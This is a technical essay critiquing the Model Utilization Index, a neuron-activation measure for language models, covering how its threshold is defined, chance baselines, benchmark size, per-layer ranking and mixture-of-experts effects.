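### 0.1 percent or 1 percent in mixture-of-experts models

*Beyond Benchmarks* gives two values for the threshold. The main text sets it at the top 1‰ (0.1 percent) of neurons, and the captions of the main results also give 0.1 percent. The appendix sets it at the top 1 percent, both in words and in the formula.

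The paper's robustness checks show that the captions are right. DeepSeek-V2 has an MUI of 5.4 percent on GSM8K at a threshold of 0.08 percent and 10.2 percent at 0.2 percent. The main result, 6.3 percent, lies between the two, close to the lower one. At a threshold of 1 percent, it would have to be above 10.2 percent, since loosening the threshold can only add neurons. The appendix most likely has a percent sign where it should have a per-mille sign.

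It is also unclear what the 0.1 percent is a share of. The paper uses N for the number of neurons in one expert when it defines the MUI, but for the number of neurons in the model when it defines the threshold. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 66 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, each with 1,408 neurons. If the rule kept 0.1 percent of one expert, each response could activate only one neuron per layer, and the 164 HumanEval problems together could activate at most 0.18 percent of the model's neurons, but the published figure is 1.7 percent. So the percentage must apply to all 92,928 neurons in the layer, including those in experts that the router didn't select, and each response can activate up to 92 neurons per layer.

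### How high and how low the index can go

The rule limits how many neurons a response can activate, so it also limits the MUI. One response can activate at most 0.1 percent of the neurons in each layer (slightly less after rounding down), so M problems can activate at most M times 0.1 percent. For the 164 problems of HumanEval, the MUI can be at most 16.4 percent. A model could reach that limit only if no two problems activated the same neuron.

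The lowest possible MUI for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.007 percent, or one neuron per layer. This would happen if a single neuron in each layer took all 14 places in every response. If the same 14 neurons in each layer filled the 14 places in every response, the MUI would be 0.1 percent.

It also helps to know what the MUI would be if each response picked its 0.1 percent at random, independently of the others. A given neuron escapes one response with probability 0.999 and escapes all M responses with probability 0.999 to the power M, so the expected index is

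MUI by chance = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^M

For HumanEval this is 15.1 percent, not far below the ceiling, because random picks rarely coincide when there are so few. The table compares these values with Cao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Problems | Ceiling | By chance | Published MUI | Problems per activated neuron, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 164 | 16.4% | 15.1% | 1.5% | 11 |
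| MBPP | 500 | 50.0% | 39.4% | 2.7% | 19 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 100% | 69.0% | 5.0% | 23 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 100% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 38 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 5.0% | 100 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 6,511 | 100% | 99.9% | 9.0% | 72 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 100% | 100.0% | 18.0% | 78 |

All the published values are far below chance, so different problems must activate many of the same neurons. The last column estimates how many problems activate each activated neuron on average. It divides the largest possible number of activations, M times 0.1 percent of the model's neurons, by the number of neurons activated at least once. On HumanEval, the average is up to 11 of the 164 problems.

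We can write the same relation as a formula:

MUI = M × s / r

where s is the average share of neurons that a single problem activates and r is the average number of problems that activate each activated neuron. M is the same for every model tested on a benchmark, and s can't exceed 0.1 percent. Most of the room for differences between models is therefore in r, which measures how much the problems reuse the same neurons.

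This makes it hard to regard the MUI as a measure of effort, which is how Cao and colleagues describe it. If one model activated the same 14 neurons per layer on every HumanEval problem and another activated 14 new ones per layer each time, the first would have an MUI of 0.1 percent and the second about 16 percent. The rule almost entirely fixes how much a model activates on a single problem, so the difference comes from whether new problems activate different neurons.

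Cao and colleagues' experiments on the variety of test data fit this account. About 600 problems covering mathematics, coding and general tasks gave Llama-3.1 a similar MUI to 1,200 problems from one of these areas. More varied problems reuse fewer neurons, so it takes fewer problems to reach the same total.

But the share s might also differ between models. In the toy example, neuron 2 took both places in layer 1, so the first problem activated fewer neurons than it could have. If one model's 14 places typically go to seven different neurons and another's to 14, the second would have twice the MUI with the same r. None of the MUI papers reports s, although anyone who computes the MUI already has the numbers needed to calculate s.

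We also can't tell from a value below chance why the neurons recur. The chance formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be picked, but some neurons may score highly on almost any text. If we drew each HumanEval problem's 14 neurons per layer at random from a fixed pool of 215, the MUI would also be 1.5 percent, even though the problem had no effect on which neurons were picked. A more informative baseline would be the MUI on the same number of responses to unrelated prompts.

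### Why benchmarks of different sizes can't be compared

Adding a problem to a test set can raise the MUI but not lower it, because a new problem can only add neurons to the union. Larger benchmarks therefore tend to have higher values. In the table above, HumanEval has the fewest problems and the lowest MUI, and MMLU has the most problems and the highest MUI. Even if no two HumanEval problems shared an activated neuron, the MUI would reach its maximum at 16.4 percent, below the 18.0 percent that Llama-3.1 has on MMLU.

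Wang and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison. They drew 100 problems at random from each benchmark and measured the share of the full benchmark's activated neurons that these problems activated. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share was 30.1 percent on GSM8K, 31.6 percent on ARC-Challenge and 11.5 percent on MMLU. Multiplying each share by the MUI for the full benchmark gives an estimate of the MUI for 100 problems.

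| Benchmark | MUI, full benchmark | Share reached by 100 problems | Estimated MUI, 100 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 30.1% | 1.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.0% | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| MMLU | 18.0% | 11.5% | 2.1% |

The MUI is about five times as high on MMLU as on GSM8K when the full benchmarks are used, but only about twice as high with 100 problems from each. Most of the original gap therefore came from the number of problems. It makes sense that some difference remains, since MMLU covers 57 subjects.

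Dividing the MUI by the number of problems wouldn't solve this. For Llama-3.1, HumanEval's value would then be about seven times MMLU's, because MMLU has far more problems and each further problem tends to add fewer new neurons. A general correction formula would be hard to find, since the MUI levels off at different rates. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, 100 random problems out of 10,042 activated 60.8 percent of the neurons that the full set did. The simplest solution is to draw the same number of problems from each benchmark several times and compare the averages.

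The same caution applies to results from different papers. Cao and colleagues used all 14,042 MMLU problems for dense models, while *Beyond Benchmarks* used 4,000 for mixture-of-experts models and cut BIG-bench Hard from 6,511 problems to 2,000. Llama-3.1's 18.0 percent on MMLU and GPT-OSS-20B's 6.8 percent therefore come from different test sets. Adjusting for the number of problems wouldn't be enough, because *Beyond Benchmarks* chose problems by Wang and colleagues' method, which picks those that activate as many new neurons as possible. In Llama-3.1, 2,082 MMLU problems chosen this way activated 80 percent of the neurons that the full benchmark activates. A model may therefore have a higher MUI on 4,000 chosen problems than on 4,000 random ones, though no higher than on the full set.

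## Why set the threshold by layer and as a percentage?

Three simpler rules for deciding which neurons count as activated can all give different results for two models merely because the models' scores have different scales or their layers have different widths. An absolute cut-off applies one value, such as 0.5, to the whole model. Global top-k ranks the neurons of all layers together and keeps the highest k. A fixed-count rule keeps the same number of neurons in every layer, for example 15.

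### One cut-off for the whole model

An absolute cut-off is easy to apply and lets the number of activated neurons vary from token to token. But it only works if a score of 0.5 means roughly the same thing across layers and models, which usually isn't the case.

The scale of activations can change a lot from layer to layer. In Qwen 3, the smallest activation that Shabalin and Piotrowski kept grew about tenfold between the early and late layers. They say this happens because Qwen 3 doesn't normalize the output of its feed-forward blocks, so the hidden state grows in the late layers and the activations grow with it. Gemma 3 has an extra normalization step at that point.

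A single cut-off is useless when activations in one layer are ten times larger than in another. Suppose the activations in an early and a late layer both follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails, but the late layer's values are ten times larger. A cut-off that keeps 0.1 percent of the early layer's neurons will keep 50 percent of the late layer's. Raising it until it keeps 0.1 percent of the late layer's neurons will exclude practically all of the early layer's. Real activations probably have heavier tails, which would make the contrast less extreme.

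The same study offers some evidence that the top neurons of each layer are worth selecting. To test whether transcoders explain a model better than its own neurons do, Shabalin and Piotrowski built sparsified versions of several models, keeping only the 32, 64 or 128 neurons per layer with the largest absolute activations for each token. Switching off the other neurons worked badly in Gemma 3 4B. But after they trained a linear correction for each layer's output, the sparsified model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a version built from transcoders, even though the transcoders reproduced the blocks' outputs more accurately. They trained the correction partly on the similarity of the predictions, which gave the neurons an advantage. Still, a few dozen of the 10,240 neurons in each layer evidently carry much of the information needed for a given token.

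Activation scales also differ between models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families and recorded the largest absolute activation in each. It was 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B and about 1,850 in the same-sized Qwen3.5-27B. In both pairs compared, the mixture-of-experts model had a much lower peak than the dense one, for example 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 35,328 in Qwen3-32B. The peak can also change during training. In Ling-mini, it rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

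This is only indirect evidence about neurons. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the hidden state between blocks, and the survey didn't record the activations of gated neurons. A maximum is also a poor guide to typical values. Still, the peaks in some models, such as Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, jump in the early or middle layers and then stay high, while those in Qwen3.5 and Gemma grow gradually. If neuron activations behave similarly, dividing all of a model's scores by one number wouldn't make them comparable with another model's.

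Scoring neurons by projection doesn't solve the problem either. Models like Llama 3.1 normalize the hidden state before every attention module, every feed-forward block and the unembedding matrix. Suppose we multiply the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention modules and feed-forward blocks by ten. The hidden state becomes ten times larger, but each normalization step removes the factor, so the model's predictions stay the same. Each neuron now adds a vector ten times as long, and its projection onto the output token is also ten times as large because it ignores the final normalization. With an absolute cut-off, more neurons would count as activated even though the model behaves identically.

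### Ranking all layers together

Global top-k handles that last example correctly, because multiplying every score in the model by ten doesn't change which neurons rank highest. Within a model, however, it works just like an absolute cut-off. Neurons in every layer have to reach the same k-th highest score, so most of the selected neurons come from layers with larger scores.

Suppose a model has 32 equally wide layers and Laplace-distributed scores whose scale grows by a constant factor per layer, so that it is ten times as large in the last layer as in the first. If we keep the top 0.1 percent of neurons across the whole model, about 98 percent of those kept are in the last eight layers, and almost none are in the first sixteen. The model's MUI could hardly rise above 25 percent, however varied the test set. A model with the same scale in every layer would have no such limit, so comparing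 the two would partly reflect how they normalize their blocks' outputs.

Cao and colleagues tried global top-k among other rules on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found that the models' MUI ranking stayed the same. But this is a weak test because all three models have the Llama design and 32 layers, so their scores may well grow in a similar way. Global top-k is also less of a problem when comparing several answers from one model, as *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* does, because every answer passes through the same layers.

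### Neuron coverage in software testing

Software testers had already faced this choice with image and speech networks. For ordinary programs, they measure code coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage, which counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. It is meant to estimate how much of a network's logic the test inputs explore.

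Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019), in *FakeSpotter*, describe that threshold as a single one for all layers and call it "too rough", since each layer plays its own role in representing the input. They set a separate threshold for each layer, equal to the average output of its neurons over a set of training images:

threshold(l) = sum of all outputs in layer l, over all neurons and training images / (number of neurons × number of images)

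One study counted a neuron in a face-recognition network as activated if its output was above its layer's average. The study then trained a small classifier on the number of activated neurons in each layer. The classifier distinguished real faces from AI-generated ones with an average accuracy of more than 90 percent.

A per-layer ranking had appeared a year earlier. *DeepGauge* (2018) defines top-k neuron coverage as

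coverage = |⋃ₓ ⋃ₗ top_k(x, l)| / number of neurons in the network

where x runs over the test inputs, l runs over the layers, and top_k(x, l) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer l. This is the MUI with a fixed count instead of a percentage, the neuron's output as its score, and one set of outputs per input instead of one per token. *DeepSonar*, by Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), then used both a per-layer average and a per-layer top-k to detect synthetic voices.

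The formula may be nearly the same, but testers interpret it differently. In *DeepGauge*, a high value is good because it means the test set has exercised more of the network. Cao and colleagues, who don't cite this work, regard a low MUI as the sign of a capable model. When they hold the model fixed, however, they also interpret the MUI as testers do, treating a higher value as evidence of more varied data.

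Later coverage measures resemble some of the alternatives discussed above. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes two top-k measures, one for a single time step and one for several, much like a cut per token and a cut per response. It also describes DeepCon, which scores a neuron by its output times its connection weight to the next layer. Like projection, this score depends on where the neuron's output goes as well as its size.

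### Why the scale of a layer drops out

The main advantage of ranking within layers is that multiplying all the scores in a layer by the same positive number leaves the set of activated neurons unchanged. The proof is short. Recall that a neuron is activated if at least one of its scores s reaches the cut-off η, which is the n-th highest score in the layer:

s ≥ η

Now multiply every score in the layer by c > 0. The order of the scores stays the same, so the n-th highest is the same entry as before, with the new value cη. The condition becomes

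cs ≥ cη

which is true exactly when s ≥ η. The same neurons are activated, and since the MUI depends only on which neurons these are, it doesn't change either. The factor c can differ from layer to layer and from model to model.

This example has two layers of five neurons. The scores are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 in layer 1, and 4, 2, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in layer 2. The table shows how many neurons each rule selects before and after we multiply the layer 2 scores by ten.

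| Rule | Layer 1, before | Layer 2, before | Layer 1, after | Layer 2, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score above 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Top 3 of both layers together | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Score above the layer's average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top 40% of each layer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under global top-k, layer 1 loses both of its activated neurons although none of its own scores has changed.

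The per-layer average also passes this test, because it grows by the same factor as the scores. So does another rule Cao and colleagues tried, which keeps every neuron whose score is at least a set fraction of the layer's highest. Unlike these two rules, a ranking is unaffected by any change that preserves the order of the scores. If we square the original scores in layer 2, the top 40 percent are still the same two neurons, but the average is now about 4.5 and only one neuron is above it. This could matter when comparing models with different activation functions, such as ReLU and squared ReLU.

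For raw activations, removing the layer's scale is clearly right, since rescaling the weights can change that scale without changing what the layer computes. The case is less clear for projection scores, which such rescaling doesn't affect. If a late layer has higher projection scores than an early one, it may be contributing more to the output token. The layer-wise rule still selects the same number of neurons from both layers, which may hide differences in how many neurons they use.

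### A percentage or a count

A fixed count per layer has the same invariance, since the proof only requires that n stay the same. Most transformers have the same width in every layer, so a count and a percentage are equivalent within one model. They differ when we compare models of different widths.

A thought experiment shows why a percentage suits a measure like the MUI better than a fixed count. Suppose every neuron in a model is split into two copies, each with the same input weights and half of the original output vector. Together the copies add what the original neuron did, so the new model computes the same function with twice as many neurons. Both copies have the same score, so the ranking lists each original neuron twice in a row. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1 percent of the width would go from 14 neurons to 28, which are the copies of the original top 14. The number of activated neurons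 and the total number both double, so the MUI stays the same. A fixed count of 14 would include only the copies of the original top seven, and the MUI would almost certainly fall even though the model computes the same function.

This shows that a fixed count introduces an effect of width. It doesn't prove that the percentage rule removes every such effect, because real wide models don't consist of duplicates.

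Cao and colleagues choose a percentage for a similar reason. The MUI divides by the total number of neurons, so they also set the threshold as a proportion of the layer width. Their results for a fixed count of 15 neurons per layer show how much this choice matters. The table lists the layer widths, the MMLU figures given earlier, and the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The MUI values are percentages computed with projection scores.

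| Model | Width | 15 neurons as a share of the width | MMLU, top 0.1% | MMLU, top 15 | ARC, top 0.1% | ARC, top 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 11,008 | 0.136% | 27.4 | 33.6 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11,008 | 0.136% | 17.6 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 11,008 | 0.136% | 21.3 | 25.5 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14,336 | 0.105% | 18.0 | 18.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
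| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18,944 | 0.079% | 17.7 | 16.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

A fixed count of fifteen neurons is 1.36 per thousand of a layer's neurons in Llama-2 but 0.79 per thousand in Qwen2.5. On MMLU, Llama-2 has the lowest MUI of the five models under the percentage rule and the third lowest under the fixed count. However, the percentage rule puts Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 so close together that their order means little, while the fixed count spreads them over more than five points, with the wider models having lower MUI. On ARC, Llama-3.1 has a lower MUI than Qwen2.5 under the percentage rule and a higher one under the fixed count.

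The same effect appears on two other benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Llama-3.1 goes from a higher MUI than Qwen1.5 to a lower one. On BIG-bench Hard, it goes from the second-highest MUI of the five to the second-lowest. (Cao and colleagues report slightly different accuracies for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 on that benchmark in the two sets of results, so they may have used different runs.) The order doesn't change on GSM8K or on the coding benchmark MBPP, where the gaps between the models are larger relative to the effect of the rule.

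The MUI changes proportionally less than the number of neurons kept. Keeping 15 neurons per layer instead of 11 is a 36 percent increase, but it raises the MUI of the three narrow models by only 20 to 23 percent on MMLU. Other problems must already have activated many of the extra neurons.

To see how large the bias could get without this reuse, we can again assume that each response activates a random set of neurons. With 15 neurons per layer, the 164 problems of HumanEval would give Llama-2 an MUI of 20.0 percent and Qwen2.5 an MUI of 12.2 percent, even though both models behave the same way. With 0.1 percent of each layer's width, the values would be 15.1 and 14.4 percent. The small remaining gap comes from rounding the number of neurons down.

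The choice of rule also affects Cao and colleagues' main claim, that more capable models activate a smaller share of their neurons. A fixed count lowers the MUI of wide models relative to narrow ones, and the two widest of these five models are also the two most accurate on MMLU. The fixed count therefore makes the claim look better supported than it is. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and MUI on MMLU is −0.4 with the percentage rule and −0.9 with the fixed count. On the other six benchmarks, the fixed count either strengthens the negative correlation or leaves it unchanged. Cao and colleagues avoided this artefact by choosing a percentage, though five models are too few to establish the correlation under either rule.

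A fixed count is harmless when the layers are equally wide. Cao and colleagues use a fixed count of the top 50 features per layer when they calculate the MUI from sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. All their autoencoders have about 128,000 features, so 50 is the same percentage throughout.

A count can also be better than a percentage when the number of active units matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare neurons with transcoder features, which is fair only if both methods are allowed about the same number of active units per token. Their models range in width from 6,144 neurons per layer in Qwen 3 1.7B to 21,504 in Gemma 3 27B, so 64 neurons are 1.04 percent of a layer in the first and 0.30 percent in the second. This difference would distort a comparison of the share of activated neurons between the two models, but it doesn't affect the comparison between neurons and transcoders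 within each model.

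## Which differences between architectures survive the percentage rule?

Cao and colleagues set the threshold as a percentage to keep the MUI "invariant to model size". The percentage removes the effects of layer width and score scale, but large and small models may still reuse their neurons to different degrees. Their own results show that the MUI can still differ a lot between models of different sizes.

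### Small and large models of the same family

The table compares five pairs of dense models. The last column gives the range, across seven benchmarks, of the larger model's MUI divided by the smaller one's. The layer and neuron counts come from the models' published configurations.

| Family | Layers × width, smaller model | Layers × width, larger model | MUI on GSM8K | MUI on MMLU | Ratio, seven benchmarks |
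| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, 7B and 13B | 32 × 11,008 | 40 × 13,824 | 6.0 → 4.6 | 27.4 → 26.7 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 7B and 13B | 32 × 11,008 | 40 × 13,824 | 4.3 → 4.1 | 17.6 → 16.5 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat, 7B and 14B | 32 × 11,008 | 40 × 13,696 | 3.7 → 5.4 | 21.3 → 32.7 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B and 14B | 28 × 18,944 | 48 × 13,824 | 2.3 → 5.3 | 17.7 → 31.1 | 1.8–2.3 |
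| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B and 14B | 28 × 18,944 | 48 × 13,824 | 4.3 → 4.5 | 34.4 → 31.5 | 0.9–1.0 |

The two Qwen2.5-Instruct models are almost equally accurate on GSM8K, at 84.5 and 84.7 percent, but the larger one activates more than twice the share of its neurons. Llama-2 13B is more accurate than Llama-2 7B (36.2 against 25.8 percent), yet their MUI hardly differs.

One possible cause is the models' shape. Qwen2.5-14B has many more layers than Qwen2.5-7B, but each layer is narrower. Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many activations a model can lose before its accuracy drops. They also saw small departures from their overall trends and attributed them to uneven growth in depth and width, especially in Qwen.

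But shape can't be the whole explanation. The Coder models have the same shapes as the Instruct models, but their MUI barely changes with size. Llama-2 and Qwen1.5 also grow in nearly the same way, from 32 layers of 11,008 neurons to 40 layers of just under 14,000, but only Qwen1.5's MUI rises.

The Coder results suggest that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the unusual model, rather than the 14B one. It has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but about half the MUI on every benchmark, so training can change the MUI as much as doubling the number of parameters appears to. Qwen's developers may have trained the two Instruct models differently in a way that affects the MUI, but these results can't show whether they did.

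Some of the differences may also be noise. Cao and colleagues measured the MUI of OLMo-2-7B at eight points during training, and the first five values on GSM8K were 6.4, 4.3, 6.3, 4.8 and 6.8 percent. A difference like Vicuna's, between 6.0 and 4.6, is no larger than these jumps. Qwen1.5's rise on GSM8K is similar in size, but the rise appears on all seven benchmarks, and OLMo's MUI is much steadier on MMLU. The Qwen differences are therefore probably real, whatever causes them.

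Larger models might also have more neurons that matter for only a few problems. On GSM8K, the MUI implies that the average activated neuron in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is activated by up to 57 problems, compared with up to 25 in the 14B model. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from less reuse and how much from more neurons per response.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) used a different measure. It scored feed-forward neurons and attention channels by their signed contributions to a predicted token, then traced those contributions back through the model. Across twelve models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, a single prediction drew on one to three percent of the model, and this share didn't grow with size. This is compatible with the Qwen results because the MUI covers a whole test set. A larger model could use the same share of its neurons for each prediction as a smaller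 one, but change more of them from one problem to the next.

Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation grows with model size in most families, including Qwen2.5. But ranking neurons within a layer removes any change of scale shared by the whole layer, so larger activations alone wouldn't double the MUI.

OpenAI's open-weight mixture-of-experts models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, show an even larger gap. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the 120B model has an MUI of 4.4 percent on GSM8K and the 20B model has 1.6 percent, although the smaller model is slightly more accurate (87.9 against 85.7 percent). Across the seven benchmarks, the larger model's MUI is 2.1 to 2.8 times as high. The choice of score may contribute to the gap. The 20B model's MUI is this low only when neurons are scored by projection, and the paper gives no raw-activation figures for the 120B model. The number of experts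 may also contribute.

### Experts that don't run

For each token, GPT-OSS-20B runs four of the 32 experts in each layer, and GPT-OSS-120B runs four of 128. Each expert in both models has 2,880 neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight of 128 experts per layer, each with 768 neurons. As DeepSeek-V2-Lite's results showed, the rule's 0.1 percent is a share of all the neurons in a layer, including those in experts that didn't run.

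The table also includes the other two possible readings of N in *Beyond Benchmarks*, the number of neurons in one expert and the number in the whole model. For each reading, it shows the number of places a response gets in each layer, rounded down, and that number as a percentage of the neurons that run for one token.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons per layer | 92,160 | 368,640 | 98,304 |
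| Neurons that run per token | 11,520 | 11,520 | 6,144 |
| Share of the layer that runs | 12.5% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| Places if N is one expert | 2 (0.02%) | 2 (0.02%) | 0 (0%) |
| Places if N is one layer | 92 (0.8%) | 368 (3.2%) | 98 (1.6%) |
| Places if N is the whole model | 2,211 (19%) | 13,271 (115%) | 4,718 (77%) |

Evidence from these models also suggests that N is the number of neurons in a layer. If N were the number in one expert, the rule would select no neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If N were the number in the whole model, a single response could activate up to 2.4 percent of the neurons in GPT-OSS-20B, but all 1,319 GSM8K problems together activate only 1.6 percent.

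The top 0.1 percent of a layer's neurons is 0.8 percent of the neurons that run for a token in GPT-OSS-20B and 3.2 percent in GPT-OSS-120B. In a dense model it is 0.1 percent, because every neuron runs for every token.

These shares shrink as a response gets longer, because different tokens use different experts. If every expert runs at least once during a response, the places again make up 0.1 percent of the neurons that ran. However, the cut-off is still the 92nd highest score in one GPT-OSS model and the 368th in the other, even though answers of the same length give both models the same number of scores to rank in each layer.

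Suppose we replace every expert in GPT-OSS-20B with four identical copies and have the router pick one copy of each expert it selects. The new model computes the same function and still runs 11,520 neurons per layer for each token. But each layer now has 368,640 neurons, so the rule keeps 368 scores instead of 92.

This is like raising the original model's threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-OSS-20B's MUI on GSM8K rises from 1.6 to 2.9 percent when the threshold doubles to 0.2 percent. If another doubling raised the MUI by the same factor, it would be about 5.3 percent at a threshold of 0.4 percent. The copied model would have the same MUI if the test set activated all four copies of each of these neurons. If the router always chose the same copy, the MUI would be a quarter of that, or about 1.3 percent.

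The MUI could therefore be anywhere between 1.3 and 5.3 percent for a model that computes exactly the same function as GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B's 4.4 percent is within this range. That doesn't prove that the number of experts causes the gap, since the real 120B model doesn't consist of copies and also has more layers. But it does mean that we can't attribute the gap to how the models solve the problems. (Duplicating the neurons of a dense model left the MUI unchanged, because both copies always ran and had the same score.)

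Other mixture-of-experts models fit this explanation. The next table compares four pairs, again with configurations published by the developers.

| Pair | Share of the layer that runs per token | MUI of larger model ÷ MUI of smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | 12.5% → 3.1% | 2.1–2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite and V2 | 12.1% → 4.9% | 1.3–1.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Coder-V2 | 12.1% → 4.9% | 1.4–1.9 |
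| Qwen3-30B-A3B and 235B-A22B | 6.3% → 6.3% | 0.8–0.9 |

The MUI rises in the pairs where the larger model runs a smaller share of the layer, and it rises most where that share falls most. In Qwen3, where the share stays the same, the MUI falls slightly. Four pairs from three families are too few to be sure of this pattern, especially because the larger Qwen3 model is a reasoning version with a much higher output limit. The MUI can also rise with size in models without experts, as it does in the dense Qwen models.

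Leaving rarely used experts out of the denominator doesn't remove the GPT-OSS gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* also calculates the MUI within "key experts", which are experts with activated neurons in at least 60 percent of the problems. On GSM8K, this MUI is 3.1 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 10.5 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger ratio than with all experts included. The larger model still has four times as many places for each response.

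A fairer rule would set the number of places as a percentage of the neurons that run for one token, which would give both GPT-OSS models 11 places per layer. But the researcher would still have to choose a denominator for the MUI, and many of the neurons that run do very little. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) found that most neurons within the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have gate values close to zero.

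Shared experts, which run for every token, cause a further difference between architectures. GPT-OSS has none. In the models with shared experts that *Beyond Benchmarks* tested on MMLU, the ten most frequently activated experts were all shared. Shared experts probably make it easier for different problems to reuse the same neurons, which would lower the MUI, but the paper doesn't test this separately.

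### Long answers and different tokens

A cut-off per response limits how many neurons a long answer can activate, but the length of the answer may still affect the MUI.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of length within individual models. They drew sets of 600, 900 and 1,200 problems, split the texts into long and short at half the maximum length, and compared the MUI of the two groups using a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one group tends to rank higher than the other. None of the differences was statistically significant. But they don't state how many MUI values were in each group, and with too few, the test can't produce a significant result. If each group had three values, for example, the p-value couldn't be lower than 0.1, even if every long set had a higher MUI than every short one.

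*Beyond Benchmarks* split the problems from each domain into a longer and a shorter half. In both halves, more varied problems had a higher MUI, and the paper concludes that longer chains of reasoning don't inflate the measure. But it gives the basis for the split once as "reasoning length" and once as "input length". If the split was by question length, the two halves may not differ much in answer length.

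Even if these tests concern answers, they cover only the range of lengths that one model normally produces, and lengths can differ far more between models. *Beyond Benchmarks* limited ordinary models to 1,024 tokens per answer, Qwen3-235B to 16,384 and the GPT-OSS models to 131,072. Few answers will come near the highest limit, but a reasoning model can easily write ten times as much as an ordinary one.

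A longer answer could even lower the MUI. Suppose a layer has 14 places, and one neuron scores higher than all the others on every tenth token. In an answer of 100 tokens, that neuron fills ten places. The other four can go to four different neurons, so five neurons are activated in total. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same neuron has 100 very high scores and fills all 14 places, so only one neuron is activated. But a long answer may also cover more topics or use several approaches, which could activate neurons that a short answer wouldn't.

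In Cao and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B mostly has a lower MUI than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has a higher MUI than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which shares its base model, on five of six benchmarks and the same MUI on the sixth. The two distilled reasoning models could write much longer answers, but their training also differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length.

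GPT-OSS would allow a better test because users can set its reasoning effort. *Beyond Benchmarks* used the default setting and notes that its accuracy was about the same as at the high setting. Measuring the MUI at each setting would show the effect of answer length with the same weights and problems. Another option is to calculate the MUI from only the first few hundred tokens of each answer, although in a reasoning model these may contain a different kind of text.

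Tokenisation also makes models harder to compare. Each model family usually has its own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Llama 3.1 can represent up to three digits as one token, while Qwen2.5 uses a separate token for every digit. The number 480 is therefore one token in Llama 3.1 and three in Qwen2.5.

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects both the number of scores in the list and what the projection score measures. Qwen2.5 produces three sets of scores for 480, which reflect how much a neuron supports "4", "8" or "0", while Llama 3.1 produces one set, which reflects how much it supports "480". Tokens for the ten digits can represent every number in GSM8K, so Qwen2.5 might reuse the same neurons more often than a model with about a thousand number tokens. This could be one reason for its low MUI on that benchmark, but Llama-2 also splits numbers into single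 digits and its MUI there is much higher.

Neither MUI paper tests the effect of tokenisation. Tokenisation can't explain the gaps between Qwen2.5-7B and 14B or between the two GPT-OSS models, because models in the same family share a tokeniser. For other comparisons, researchers could run both models on the same text and add up each neuron's scores over all the tokens of a word or number, so that each word or number counts once, however many tokens it has.

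### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid many of these problems, because researchers can choose dictionaries of the same size for models with different layer widths. Cao and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B this way, using the public Llama Scope and Gemma Scope autoencoders. These autoencoders represent the hidden state after each layer, so this version of the MUI measures which features are present there rather than which feed-forward neurons contributed to it.

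Cao and colleagues matched the autoencoders on dictionary size and on the average number of active features. Each dictionary has about 128,000 features, and about 50 of them are active for a typical token. Llama Scope's autoencoders keep the 50 strongest features for every token. Gemma Scope's give each feature its own learned cut-off, so the number of active features varies from token to token. For each layer of Gemma, the researchers therefore chose an autoencoder whose average was close to 50.

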